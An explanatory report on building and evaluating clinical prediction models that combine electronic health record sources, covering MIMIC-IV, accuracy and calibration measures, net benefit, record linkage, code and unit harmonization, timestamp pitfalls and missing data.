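# Reliability and safety of AI that combines medical data from many sources

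## The data, the models and the measures of accuracy

Clinical prediction models estimate the probability that a patient has a disease or will later have an event such as a cardiac arrest or a return to hospital. Older models are short formulas that a doctor can calculate from a few measurements. Newer ones mostly come from machine learning, in which a computer program fits the formula to the records of many past patients. Some of these combine several kinds of data, such as blood tests with chest X-rays, or vital signs with doctors' notes. Research on such combinations is recent and growing. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning and Machine Learning Applications* (Pan, Chang and colleagues, 2026) included 3 studies from 2020 and 21 from 2024 that combine clinical data over time.

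The data come from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file in which a care provider keeps a patient's measurements, diagnoses, treatments and notes. Each kind of data about a patient is a source, which technical papers usually call a "modality". Fusion means combining several sources in one model to produce one prediction. A single-source model uses only one source and is the baseline for measuring what fusion adds.

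### What a hospital records about one patient

Much of the published research draws on the same patients. MIMIC-IV is a de-identified database of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, open to researchers who complete a training course and sign a data agreement. The current release covers 364,627 patients, 546,028 hospital admissions and 94,458 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). All the patients came through the emergency department or an intensive care unit. The team deliberately left the data uncleaned, so it contains implausible values, as the records in a working hospital would.

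*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), an earlier description of the database, charts one patient's hospital stay. The patient entered intensive care after a cardiac arrest, moved to a general ward, had an operation, returned to intensive care as planned and eventually went home. A patient like this can generate nine kinds of data.

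| Source | Who or what produces it | How often it arrives | Why it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | Monitors and nurses | Minutes to an hour apart in intensive care, up to 12 hours apart on a ward | To catch deterioration |
| Laboratory results | The laboratory, from a sample a clinician ordered | Often daily, more often in severe illness | To answer a clinical question or follow a treatment |
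| Notes and reports | Doctors, nurses, radiologists | At admission, during the stay, after each scan, at discharge | To inform colleagues |
| Images | Radiographers | A few times per stay, or never | To confirm or exclude a suspected problem |
| Electrocardiograms (ECGs) | Nurses or technicians | On arrival and when symptoms call for one | To check the heart's rhythm and blood supply |
| Medication | Prescribers, pharmacists, nurses | With every order and every dose | To get the right drug to the patient |
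| Billing codes | Professional coders | Once, after discharge | To obtain payment |
| Genomic data | A sequencing laboratory | Usually once | To find inherited disease or choose a cancer drug |
| Wearables | The patient's own device | Seconds to minutes apart, with gaps when the patient takes it off | To follow fitness or a long-term illness |

Staff measure a patient more often when they believe the patient is more ill. British wards use NEWS2, a score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017), nurses take vital signs at least every 12 hours for a score of 0, every four to six hours for a score of 1 to 4, every hour from a score of 5, and continuously from a score of 7. The number of readings therefore carries information about illness, regardless of their values. Treatment also affects when staff take readings. The Boston patient's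 temperature readings cluster at the start of the stay because staff were controlling body temperature as a therapy.

The intensive-care system in Boston records both the time when each charted measurement applied and the time when a member of staff confirmed it. The gap between them matters because a model can use only the data available at its prediction time, the moment when it makes its prediction. Bacterial cultures raise the same difficulty because laboratories report interim findings to doctors while a culture grows, but MIMIC-IV holds only the final interpretation. The database therefore does not show what the doctors knew before the final result.

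The data record medication in several ways. On the fifth day, the same patient had two active prescriptions for the anti-clotting drug heparin, one for 1,000 units and one for 1,600 to 3,500. Prescriptions show what a doctor ordered, while a separate table records what the patient received. Nurses add to that table by scanning the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the drug. The hospital introduced scanning ward by ward between 2014 and 2016, so records of earlier stays may include the orders but not the doses given.

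Billing codes are added last, after discharge, when trained coders read the signed notes and assign up to 39 diagnoses from the International Classification of Diseases. Johnson and colleagues warn that the order of the diagnoses is only a rough guide to their importance, because the billing department has little reason to rank them well. Researchers still often use these codes to decide which patients had a disease.

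Sources also differ in how much data each test produces. A potassium test yields one number, while each ECG in *MIMIC-IV-ECG* (2023), a companion collection of about 800,000 ECGs, contains 60,000 (12 leads recorded for 10 seconds at 500 samples a second). Chest X-rays are in another companion database, which covers only patients admitted through the emergency department from 2011 to 2016. Linking it to MIMIC-IV therefore limits a study to a narrower group of patients.

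Researchers propose using genomic data and wearables more often than they use them. *A systematic review of challenges and proposed solutions in modeling multimodal data* (Farhadizadeh, Weymann and colleagues, 2025) describes how they could add to a CT scan in chronic lung disease: the scan shows the shape of the lungs, a wearable tracks activity and physiology in daily life, and genomic information helps to tailor the treatment. But of the 54 studies that Pan and colleagues reviewed, 48 used structured records such as laboratory values and codes, 33 used images, 30 text and 3 genetic data. The review had no category for wearables. Only five studies combined structured records, images and text.

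### Diagnosis, prognosis and forecasting

A diagnostic model estimates whether a condition is present now, for example whether a patient with a fever already has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A prognostic model estimates whether something will happen to the patient within a stated period, such as death within 30 days. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the reporting guideline for medical prediction models, uses the same division. To check a diagnosis, researchers need a reference test or an expert's verdict from about the same time. They have to wait to check a prognosis, and in the meantime doctors may prevent the event that the model predicted.

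Forecasts for a population or a hospital predict a count, such as how many people in a region will go to hospital with influenza next week or how many intensive-care beds a hospital will need on Monday. Measures of accuracy for yes-or-no outcomes therefore do not apply directly.

Diagnostic models also serve different groups of people. Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues (2026), in *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, distinguish diagnosis in people with symptoms from screening, which looks for disease in large populations, and from triage, which sorts patients by urgency. Most people in a screening programme are healthy, so other things being equal, a positive result is more likely to be false in screening than in people with symptoms.

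### How a model learns and how researchers test it

Training starts from past patients whose outcome is on file. For each one, researchers fix a prediction time, collect the values available by then and attach the label, the recorded outcome that they want the model to predict. In logistic regression, the standard method of medical statistics, the model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results:

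log-odds of the outcome = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The log-odds convert directly into a probability between 0 and 1. The computer then adjusts the weights to minimize a penalty. The usual penalty for one patient is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. For a patient who died, the penalty is 0.11 if the model had put the risk of death at 90%, and 2.3 if it had put the risk at 10%.

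Deep neural networks commonly use the same penalty, but they pass the data through many layers of weights and can start from raw pixels or waveforms instead of variables that a person chose. Fifty of the studies that Pan and colleagues reviewed used deep learning, and three used older methods. Developers train foundation models on a very large, general body of data and then adapt them to many separate tasks. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, note that machine learning has not consistently beaten well-specified statistical models, particularly in small or poorly validated studies.

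A flexible model can also fit chance patterns in its training data. If all three training patients with an unusual blood value happened to die, the model may treat that value as a predictor of death, and the pattern will not hold for new patients. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it makes accuracy on the training patients higher than accuracy on new ones. Researchers therefore hold some patients back and test the finished model on them. Collins and colleagues specify that no participant should appear in both groups, but it is easy to break this rule by splitting admissions instead of patients. In MIMIC-IV, 223,452 people account for 546,028 admissions, about 2.4 each, so splitting admissions at random puts many of the same people in both groups.

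Researchers often use a further group of patients to choose between versions of the model. Machine-learning papers tend to call the data from this group "validation data", but in medicine "validation" usually means the final test, so readers of both fields may need to check which meaning a paper uses.

When there are few patients, the result of a single split depends largely on chance. Cross-validation divides the patients into, say, ten groups, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth and rotates until every group has been the test group. Bootstrapping draws new samples from the original patients, with repeats allowed, and builds a new model on each. *Tutorial*, a guide to prediction research on blood clots, says that in both methods researchers repeat every modelling step each time, including the choice of variables. All these methods are internal validation, since the test patients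 come from the same population as the training patients. External validation, which uses patients from another site or population, is a harder test. Data leakage, the use of information that would not be available at the time of prediction, can invalidate either kind of validation.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 patients have a disease. A model raises an alarm for 80% of the patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

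| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 400 true positives | 950 false positives | 1,350 |
| No alarm | 100 false negatives | 8,550 true negatives | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, in this case 400 out of 1,350, or about 30%. About seven in ten alarms are false, even though a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% both sound good. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the distinction matters in practice because a doctor who sees an alarm doesn't yet know the patient's outcome. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients grouped by outcome, while the positive predictive value is calculated among patients who triggered an alarm.

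The positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If only 1% of the patients were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 80 true alarms and 990 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 7%. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is even less useful. It is 89.5% in the table above, but classifying everyone as healthy would give 95%.

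Most models give a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but causes more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If the model in the example gave only two outputs, alarm or no alarm, and ties counted as half, its AUROC would be 0.85 at either 1% or 5% prevalence.

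Because the AUROC does not depend on prevalence, some researchers distrust it for rare outcomes and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This curve plots precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity) over all thresholds. The AUPRC does reflect false alarms, but how good a given value is depends on how common the outcome is. In the version of MIMIC-IV that Johnson and colleagues described in 2023, 2.1% of hospital admissions and 11.6% of intensive-care stays ended in death in hospital. A model that ranked patients at random would score an AUPRC of about 0.02 on the admissions and 0.12 on the intensive-care stays, although it would be no better at the second task.

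Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling the AUROC misleading when outcomes are rare, because it should measure only ranking. They also object that the AUPRC leaves out true negatives, the people whom a model correctly spares an intervention. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that the AUPRC is not generally the better measure for comparing models on rare outcomes. Choosing models by AUPRC can also favour improvements for groups in which the outcome is more common, and so widen disparities between groups. The AUPRC is still useful alongside the prevalence when models are tested on the same patients, but comparing AUPRCs from two hospitals with different death rates reveals very little.

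### Whether the probabilities are right

Neither area measures calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies, such as whether 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a prostate cancer model whose predicted risks are all divided by 10. The ranking of patients does not change, but a man with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and declines the biopsy.

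Researchers can check calibration with a second, very small model that predicts the outcome from the first model's own predictions:

observed log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

The calibration slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. If the slope is above 1, the predictions span too narrow a range. The calibration intercept is the value of a estimated with b fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a positive value means that the model underestimates risk on average.

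Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women whose data had not been used to build it. The AUROC was 0.91, which is high, but the AUROC does not show whether predicted risks are too low overall. The predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers, while 434 women had cancer. The calibration slope of 0.93 was close to ideal, but the intercept was 0.81, which means the actual odds of cancer were about 2.2 times the predicted odds. If this shift were the same at every level of risk, a woman with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of about 20%.

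A model can do well on two summary measures of calibration and still predict risks that are too high in one range and too low in another. Van Calster and colleagues therefore treat a plot of observed frequency against predicted risk as the main tool, with separate plots for subgroups of patients when fairness is in question.

### Whether acting on the model does more good than harm

Good ranking and good calibration do not settle whether anyone should use a model. That depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless intervention, and net benefit puts the comparison into the calculation. It begins with the action threshold p, the lowest risk at which a doctor and patient would want to act. Someone who acts at 10% accepts up to nine needless interventions for each useful one, so a false positive weighs one ninth as much as a true positive. In general the weight is p/(1 − p), and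 with n patients

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. For the 10,000 patients at a 10% threshold this gives 0.04 − 0.095 × 1/9, or about 0.029. The unit is true positives per patient, so the model is worth as much as finding 29 ill people in every 1,000 with no false alarms at all. Treating everyone would find all 500 ill patients but also treat 9,500 others for nothing, and its net benefit is 0.05 − 0.95 × 1/9, or about −0.056. Treating no one scores 0. The model beats both, which is the test it has to pass.

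Net benefit is positive exactly when the positive predictive value is above the threshold. An alarm that is right 30% of the time is worth having for a patient who would act on a 10% risk, but is worse than no alarm for one who would act only if the risk were at least 40%. At 1% prevalence, where only 7% of alarms were right, the same model would do net harm even at the 10% threshold.

The threshold has to be chosen on medical grounds, and reasonable people differ on it. For ADNEX, it is the risk of cancer at which a woman would have advanced surgery instead of a more conservative operation, and clinicians from several countries put the reasonable range at 5% to 40%. At 10%, the model gave 414 true positives and 164 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for everyone would have scored 0.43, because nearly half the women had cancer. This small difference is equivalent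 to about 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, with no additional cancer missed. A surgeon could not have worked out this reduction from an AUROC of 0.91.

Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 measures and consider four results essential to report: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same four. It warns against several popular measures, especially the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that ignores true negatives. Correcting ADNEX's calibration improved its probabilities but worsened its accuracy and F1 score at the 10% threshold, so a developer who tuned the model to those scores would have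 had a reason to keep the uncorrected probabilities.

### From separate records to the bedside

These measures mean little unless the work behind them is done well. Someone must first link each patient's records and make their codes and units comparable, then deal with gaps and faulty measurements, often using imputation, which replaces a missing value with an estimate. Developers then combine the sources in a model, estimate how uncertain each prediction is and check for leaked information. They also test what the added sources contribute and how well the model works at other hospitals and in later years, where distribution shift (a difference between the training data and the data in use) can make it fail. Before letting the predictions influence care, a careful hospital runs the model on live data without showing its output to clinicians, which is called silent deployment.

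An error at one step can pass unnoticed to the next. In version 3.0 of MIMIC-IV, released in July 2024, the identification numbers of some laboratory tests changed by mistake, and Johnson and colleagues restored them that October. Until then, a program that selected a test by its old number could have returned nothing or the wrong test. According to ECGBench, a catalogue of ECG datasets, MIMIC-IV-ECG stores two of the twelve leads, aVL and aVF, in the opposite order from every other 12-lead dataset in the catalogue. A model that identifies leads by their position would confuse the two and still return a probability.

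## Linking records and making them comparable

A person who uses two hospitals has a record at each, usually under different numbers. Even within one hospital, staff sometimes register a returning patient as a new one. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 10% of hospital records are duplicates, mostly because of human error at registration. Before a model can use a patient's whole history, a program has to work out which records belong together from names, birth dates, addresses and other details that people mistype, change or leave out.

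### Deciding whether two records match

The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as linking two records if the surname, birth date and postcode all match. A typing error in any of these fields can make the rule miss a true match. Probabilistic linkage instead treats each field as evidence of whether the records belong to the same person. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) set out the mathematics, and American health systems still use the method widely.

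The method compares records in pairs and needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move house and clerks make mistakes. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, the guide to a free linkage program, puts u at about 0.5 for sex and 0.005 for surname. Each field then adds a weight to the pair's score:

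if the field agrees: log₂(m/u)

if the field disagrees: log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u))

With m = 0.95 and u = 0.01, agreement adds log₂(95), or about 6.6, and disagreement subtracts about 4.3. Each added point doubles the odds that the records match.

The score needs a starting value because most pairs of records belong to different people. Suppose two hospitals have 10,000 patients each and 5,000 people use both. Only 5,000 of the 100 million possible pairs are true matches, so the odds for a random pair are about 1 to 20,000, and the score starts at −14.3. If three fields with the values above all agree, the total is −14.3 + 3 × 6.57, or about 5.4, and the probability of a match is 2^5.4/(1 + 2^5.4), or about 98%. If one of the three disagrees, the total is −5.5 and the probability falls to about 2%. A mistyped birth date can therefore break a link unless agreement on another field, such as a telephone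 number, raises the score enough.

Hospitals rarely know m and u in advance. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) explains that the common programs estimate them without labelled examples. These programs use expectation-maximization, which starts from rough values, calculates how likely each pair is to match, re-estimates m and u from those probabilities and repeats until the values settle. Fellegi and Sunter's method then sorts the pairs into links, non-links and pairs with too little evidence to decide, which staff can check by hand.

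Adding up the weights assumes that the fields are independent. Twins break this assumption because they share a birth date and usually a surname and address, yet the method counts each agreement as separate evidence. Common names cause a similar problem because agreement on them is weaker evidence of a match. In a small worked example in *Probabilistic record linkage* (2015), agreement on "Smith" multiplies the odds of a match by 1.6, compared with five for the rarer "Sayers". Names in different scripts or in the wrong field count as disagreements even when they belong to the same person.

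### Missed links and false links

Record linkage can miss a link, which splits one person's history in two, or make a false one, which puts two people into one record. Lowering the threshold for accepting links results in fewer missed links but more false ones. In *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026) measured both errors at UCLA Health and Cedars-Sinai, whose main hospitals in Los Angeles are five miles apart. For 849,157 patients, they compared Care Everywhere, the rule-based matcher in the Epic record system, with Datavant's machine-learning program, which matches records using scrambled identifiers.

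| System | Links that were correct | Shared patients found |
|---|---|---|
| Care Everywhere | 99.6% | 61.5% |
| Datavant, strict threshold | 100% | 30.6% |
| Datavant, balanced threshold | 99.4% | 92.2% |
| Datavant, permissive threshold | 98.7% | 96.8% |

The last column is probably too favourable, because it counts as shared only those patients whom at least one of the systems found. The 98.7% also doesn't show how much less accurate the links added by the permissive threshold were. It added about 13,400 links to those of the balanced threshold, and by the study's estimates about 1,800 of these additional links (13%) were false. The false links included twins and people with similar common names and the same birth date. Care Everywhere missed patients mainly because neither hospital let it use Social Security numbers, but also because of misspellings and compound surnames (Smith at one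 hospital, Smith-Jones at the other).

England's national hospital database used a fixed set of rules to link each patient's records. When researchers applied these rules to children's intensive care records, the rules missed 4.1% of matches and made false matches at a rate of 0.2%, according to *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm* (2015). The missed matches led to a 3.8% underestimate of the readmission rate. Errors affected ethnic minority patients more. In *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* (2017), adding a probabilistic step reduced the missed matches and made readmission rates less biased for these patients.

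Other studies mostly found the same pattern. In the review *Data Linkage* (2010), seven of 14 studies found lower linkage rates in minority groups and five found no difference. Linkage quality can also vary with patients' health. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (2017) describes a linkage of mothers' and babies' hospital records with 71,884 true matches, 297 missed matches and 636 false matches. The errors were more common among premature babies and those with medical conditions, the patients for whom accuracy matters most in a model of newborn illness.

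Barboi and colleagues manually checked 62,000 pairs of records from four Indiana databases. The Fellegi-Sunter method found between 70% and 97% of true matches, depending on the age group. The size of any racial gap is unclear, because the paper gives the lowest figure for a racial group as 85% in its abstract and 58% in its results. But records for Asian, Black and white patients all linked less well in the newborn screening data than in the statewide exchange, so much of the problem lies in data quality.

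A missed link removes old diagnoses and drugs from a model's inputs, so a patient with a long history can look new and healthy. It can also make the label wrong, as when a patient who returns under another patient number is counted as not readmitted. False links mix in another person's results. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (2017) gives the example of a survivor linked to somebody else's death record.

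Hospitals that don't link their records to a death registry can miss many deaths. *Investigating Primary Care Indications* (2025) matched 3,638 patients to the Massachusetts registry and looked for their deaths in the EHR. The EHR was missing the death for 25.6% of those with a primary care doctor and 42.9% of those without one. A model trained on the EHR alone would treat the patients with missing deaths as survivors, and could wrongly learn that having no regular doctor lowers the risk of death.

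### A common structure and common codes

Even correctly linked records may use different tables, names and codes. A common data model gives them all one structure. The best-known in research is OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership), which has standard tables for data including people, conditions, drugs and measurements. It also recommends a vocabulary for each kind of data. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (Ahn, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists SNOMED CT for conditions, RxNorm for drugs and LOINC for laboratory tests and other measurements. An analysis written for one hospital's OMOP tables can then run on another's.

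FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard for exchanging data between systems. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers train a model on tables from a data warehouse, but in use the record system generally sends the patient's data to the model through FHIR. If the two routes map a test differently, the same test result gives the model different inputs.

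Standard codes can also lose what the clinician meant. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) examines a discharge summary in which a patient was "initially oriented x1", meaning oriented in only one respect, such as knowing their own name but not the place or date. A commercial program coded this as "Oriented to person, time and place". The code exists and comes from the right part of the vocabulary, but it records a confused patient as fully oriented.

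Broad categories lose information in a way that is harder to notice. Albu and colleagues advise keeping the detailed diagnosis codes alongside any grouped version, because a specific code may predict the outcome better than its group. They also warn about small changes in local menus. If one ward's system lists a "central catheter" but the mapping covers only "central venous catheter", patients with the device are left out of the data.

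### Units

Laboratories report blood glucose in either milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) or millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The number in mg/dL is about 18 times the number in mmol/L, so a normal reading of 5.5 mmol/L is 99 mg/dL. If a program labels the 5.5 as mg/dL, the patient appears to have life-threateningly low blood sugar.

Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, examined 6.34 billion results from cancer patients in the database of their employer, ConcertAI. Only 73.1% had the expected unit for their test. The rest included harmless synonyms as well as real errors, and about 7% of all results had no unit. Their program corrects a unit by checking whether converting the number or changing only its label gives a plausible result. A glucose of 110 g/dL would convert to an impossible 110,000 mg/dL,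 so the program keeps the number and changes the label to mg/dL. If both results are plausible, it picks the one closer to the usual median.

After correction, 99.7% of results had the expected unit. This figure measures agreement with the program's own table, which is weaker evidence than a check against the original laboratory reports. The program makes no change that would put a result outside the plausible range, which for glucose was 40 to 400 mg/dL. A true value of 450 mg/dL with the wrong unit is therefore not corrected, and such extreme values are often the most urgent.

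### How well language models assign codes

Mapping thousands of local terms by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using large language models. Born and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to find and code the medical terms in discharge summaries. When the models gave SNOMED CT codes without looking them up, 11% to 19% of the codes did not exist. When the models had to choose from search results, they invented almost no codes but matched far fewer of the reference codes. The drop in matches deserves less trust than the finding about invented codes, because it depends on an answer key that the team built with help from a commercial coding program, and the team works for a company with a rival product. Newer models have since overtaken the three tested.

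Checking for invented codes does not catch real codes assigned to the wrong term. When Ahn and colleagues gave a language model 48 drug names and no access to the vocabulary, it got none right. About 10% of its codes did not exist, and the rest were real codes for something else. With a tool for searching the official vocabulary, the system did better than the hospital's own experts. On 142 terms, reviewers rated 69.7% of the system's mappings optimal and 8.5% completely wrong, compared with 64.1% and 24.6% for the existing human mappings.

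How accurately a model maps laboratory tests to LOINC codes depends heavily on how many codes it must choose from. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, built a system that searches LOINC, reasons about the candidates and checks the answer. When it chose from 1,487 codes, it mapped between 81% and 90% of common laboratory tests correctly, depending on which language model it used. With all 104,054 codes, the best version's accuracy fell to about 40%. Models that answered directly, without the search, scored between 0% and 26%.

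The task is hard for people too. The two annotators who prepared Wu and colleagues' reference answers agreed on only 63.4% of tests. They mostly disagreed about the type of specimen, such as serum or plasma, and many of these disagreements would have little effect on a model's results. Some of the system's errors were more serious. For example, after a bad translation from Chinese, it coded mucus in urine as protein in urine, which can be a sign of kidney disease.

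For now, these systems are better at proposing codes than at making the final choice. The software in *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* (2026) included the right code in its first five suggestions for 92.6% of diagnoses, and cut the time for mapping and writing new concepts by about three quarters. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) discards every SNOMED CT code that its language model proposes and instead matches the names of diagnoses and findings against the official tables.

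### The times of a single test

Suppose a nurse draws blood for a lactate test at 06:40 from a patient with low blood pressure, then starts fluids at 07:00. The test result appears in the record at 08:20. Matching lactate results to blood pressure readings by result time pairs a lactate level from before the fluids with a blood pressure from after them, a combination the patient never had. Matching by collection time avoids this, but a model making a prediction at 07:00 would then use a result that wasn't available until 08:20, which is a form of data leakage.

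Albu and colleagues recommend that developers use the time when a result entered the system for inputs, because a live model can't use it any earlier. For labels, they recommend the collection time, which shows when the patient was in that condition. Keeping both times for the inputs also lets a model take account of how old a result is. For example, a positive blood culture often arrives more than a day after the nurse took the sample.

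Bedside observations have similar delays. A nurse may check a wound at 08:20 and record the check at 10:13. Some systems fill in the planned time, so a task planned for 08:00, done at 09:12 and recorded at 11:31 carries the time 08:00. If many times fall exactly on the hour, they may therefore be planned times. Some data extracts keep only the time of the last change, which makes a corrected result look newer than it is.

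### Finding the faults

Plausibility rules catch the crudest errors, especially if they take the patient's age into account. An adult can't weigh 200 grams, and a newborn can't be one metre long. Patterns across many patients reveal other errors. Hospitals know almost everyone's age, so if it is missing for 30% of patients, Albu and colleagues suspect a failed link. A sudden 18-fold change in average glucose from one month to the next would suggest a change of units.

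Comparing sites is useful because local habits cause many of these faults. Before correction, the share of results with the expected unit ranged from 63.3% to 78.5% across the three largest sources in Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson's data. In the *Data Linkage* review, 13 of 14 studies found that linkage quality differed between regions or hospitals. Hospitals also treat different patients, so an unusual average is a reason to check the original records before changing anything.

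None of these checks will find a plausible result in the wrong person's record, so somebody also has to audit a random sample of links. Bell and colleagues sampled 200 patients from each of six groups, defined by the system or threshold that had linked them, and two reviewers compared names, addresses and other details from both hospitals. In one group they found no false links, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.8%. Checking only accepted links can't reveal missed ones, so the audit should also include pairs that the program rejected, particularly those just below the threshold. Comparing the age, ethnicity and health of linked and unlinked patients shows whether the errors affect some groups more than others.

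Checks for duplicate records appear to be rare. In *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments*, a 2024 review, only one of the reviewed studies (4%) reported on them. Hospitals also need to be able to repeat any correction automatically. Albu and colleagues advise against repairing individual errors by hand, because the same kinds of error will reach the model uncorrected once it runs on live data.

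## Missing, irregular and mismeasured values

A correctly linked record still has many gaps, because hospitals mostly measure what they have a reason to measure. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) covers 707 patients of one American health system. All had a blood pressure reading and only two lacked a body mass index, but more than 99% had no result for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, probably because no doctor saw a need for the test.

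Other gaps occur because a sensor slips off a finger, a laboratory spoils a sample, or a nurse checks a patient, finds nothing wrong and writes nothing down. Some occur because the patient had the test at another hospital, a problem that Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) studied in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*.

Sicker patients tend to have fewer gaps in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues counted the days with laboratory results for 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease had about five times as many of these days as healthy patients. Researchers who keep only patients with plenty of data therefore end up with an unusually sick group. The same pattern appears in *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and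 Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026), which followed 297,861 Americans. Measurements of albumin, a blood protein, were missing for 32% of those who developed functional impairment and 51% of those who did not.

### Three classes of missing data

Statisticians classify missing values by what their chance of being missing depends on. *Multiple imputation for missing data in epidemiological and clinical research* (Sterne, White and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the classes using blood pressure as an example.

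- **Missing completely at random:** the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a blood pressure monitor breaks down. The recorded values are then a fair sample of all values.
- **Missing at random:** the chance of a gap depends only on data that the record contains. Young people may have fewer readings and lower blood pressure, but among people of the same age, the missing readings resemble the recorded ones.
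- **Missing not at random:** the missing values differ from the recorded ones even after allowing for everything in the record. People with high blood pressure may miss appointments because they have headaches.

Whether data are missing at random or missing not at random can depend on what else the hospital records. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* gives the example of doctors who order more tests for sicker patients. The absent results are missing at random if the record fully shows how sick each patient was, and missing not at random if it does not.

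The data alone cannot show whether values are missing at random. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same age and vital signs, and doctors measure lactate, a marker of poor circulation, in 400 of them. The result is high in 100. If the other results are missing at random, about 150 of the 600 untested patients also have high lactate. If the doctors chose to test the patients who looked ill, perhaps only 30 do. The database is identical in both cases, so the only way to find out is to test some of the other 600.

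*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the decision to order a test depends on the quantity it measures, no analysis of the records can recover how that quantity is distributed among untested patients. Sterne and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis under different assumptions about the missing values to see how much the conclusions change.

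### Filling the gap with an estimate

The simplest form of imputation replaces each missing value with the average. To see what can go wrong, take an invented model that predicts death from lactate alone:

log-odds of death = −4 + 0.8 × lactate (in mmol/L)

Four patients have lactate results of 1.0, 1.2, 1.8 and 4.0, which average 2.0. A fifth patient's lactate is 6.0, but the laboratory has lost the sample, so the model uses the average instead. It calculates a risk of 8% rather than the 69% that the true value would give, and an alarm set at 20% does not go off. A healthy patient with an unmeasured lactate of 1.0 also gets 8% instead of 4%, so the model can no longer distinguish the two patients.

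Carrying the last value forward assumes that nothing has changed since the last measurement. This is reasonable for an adult's height, and often for a stable patient's blood sodium over a few hours. It fails when a patient's condition changes faster than staff measure it. If the fifth patient had a lactate of 1.4 the evening before, the model would estimate the risk at 5%, and nothing in the input would show that the value was old.

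Multiple imputation uses the patient's other data to estimate a range of plausible values for each gap. A program fills the gaps with random draws from these ranges and repeats this to make, say, ten complete copies of the dataset. Analysts fit the model to each copy and combine the results. If patients with low blood pressure and a fast pulse usually have high lactate, the fifth patient would get mostly high values, and the differences between the copies would reflect the remaining uncertainty. The standard method assumes that values are missing at random and that the program has modelled the relationships between variables correctly.

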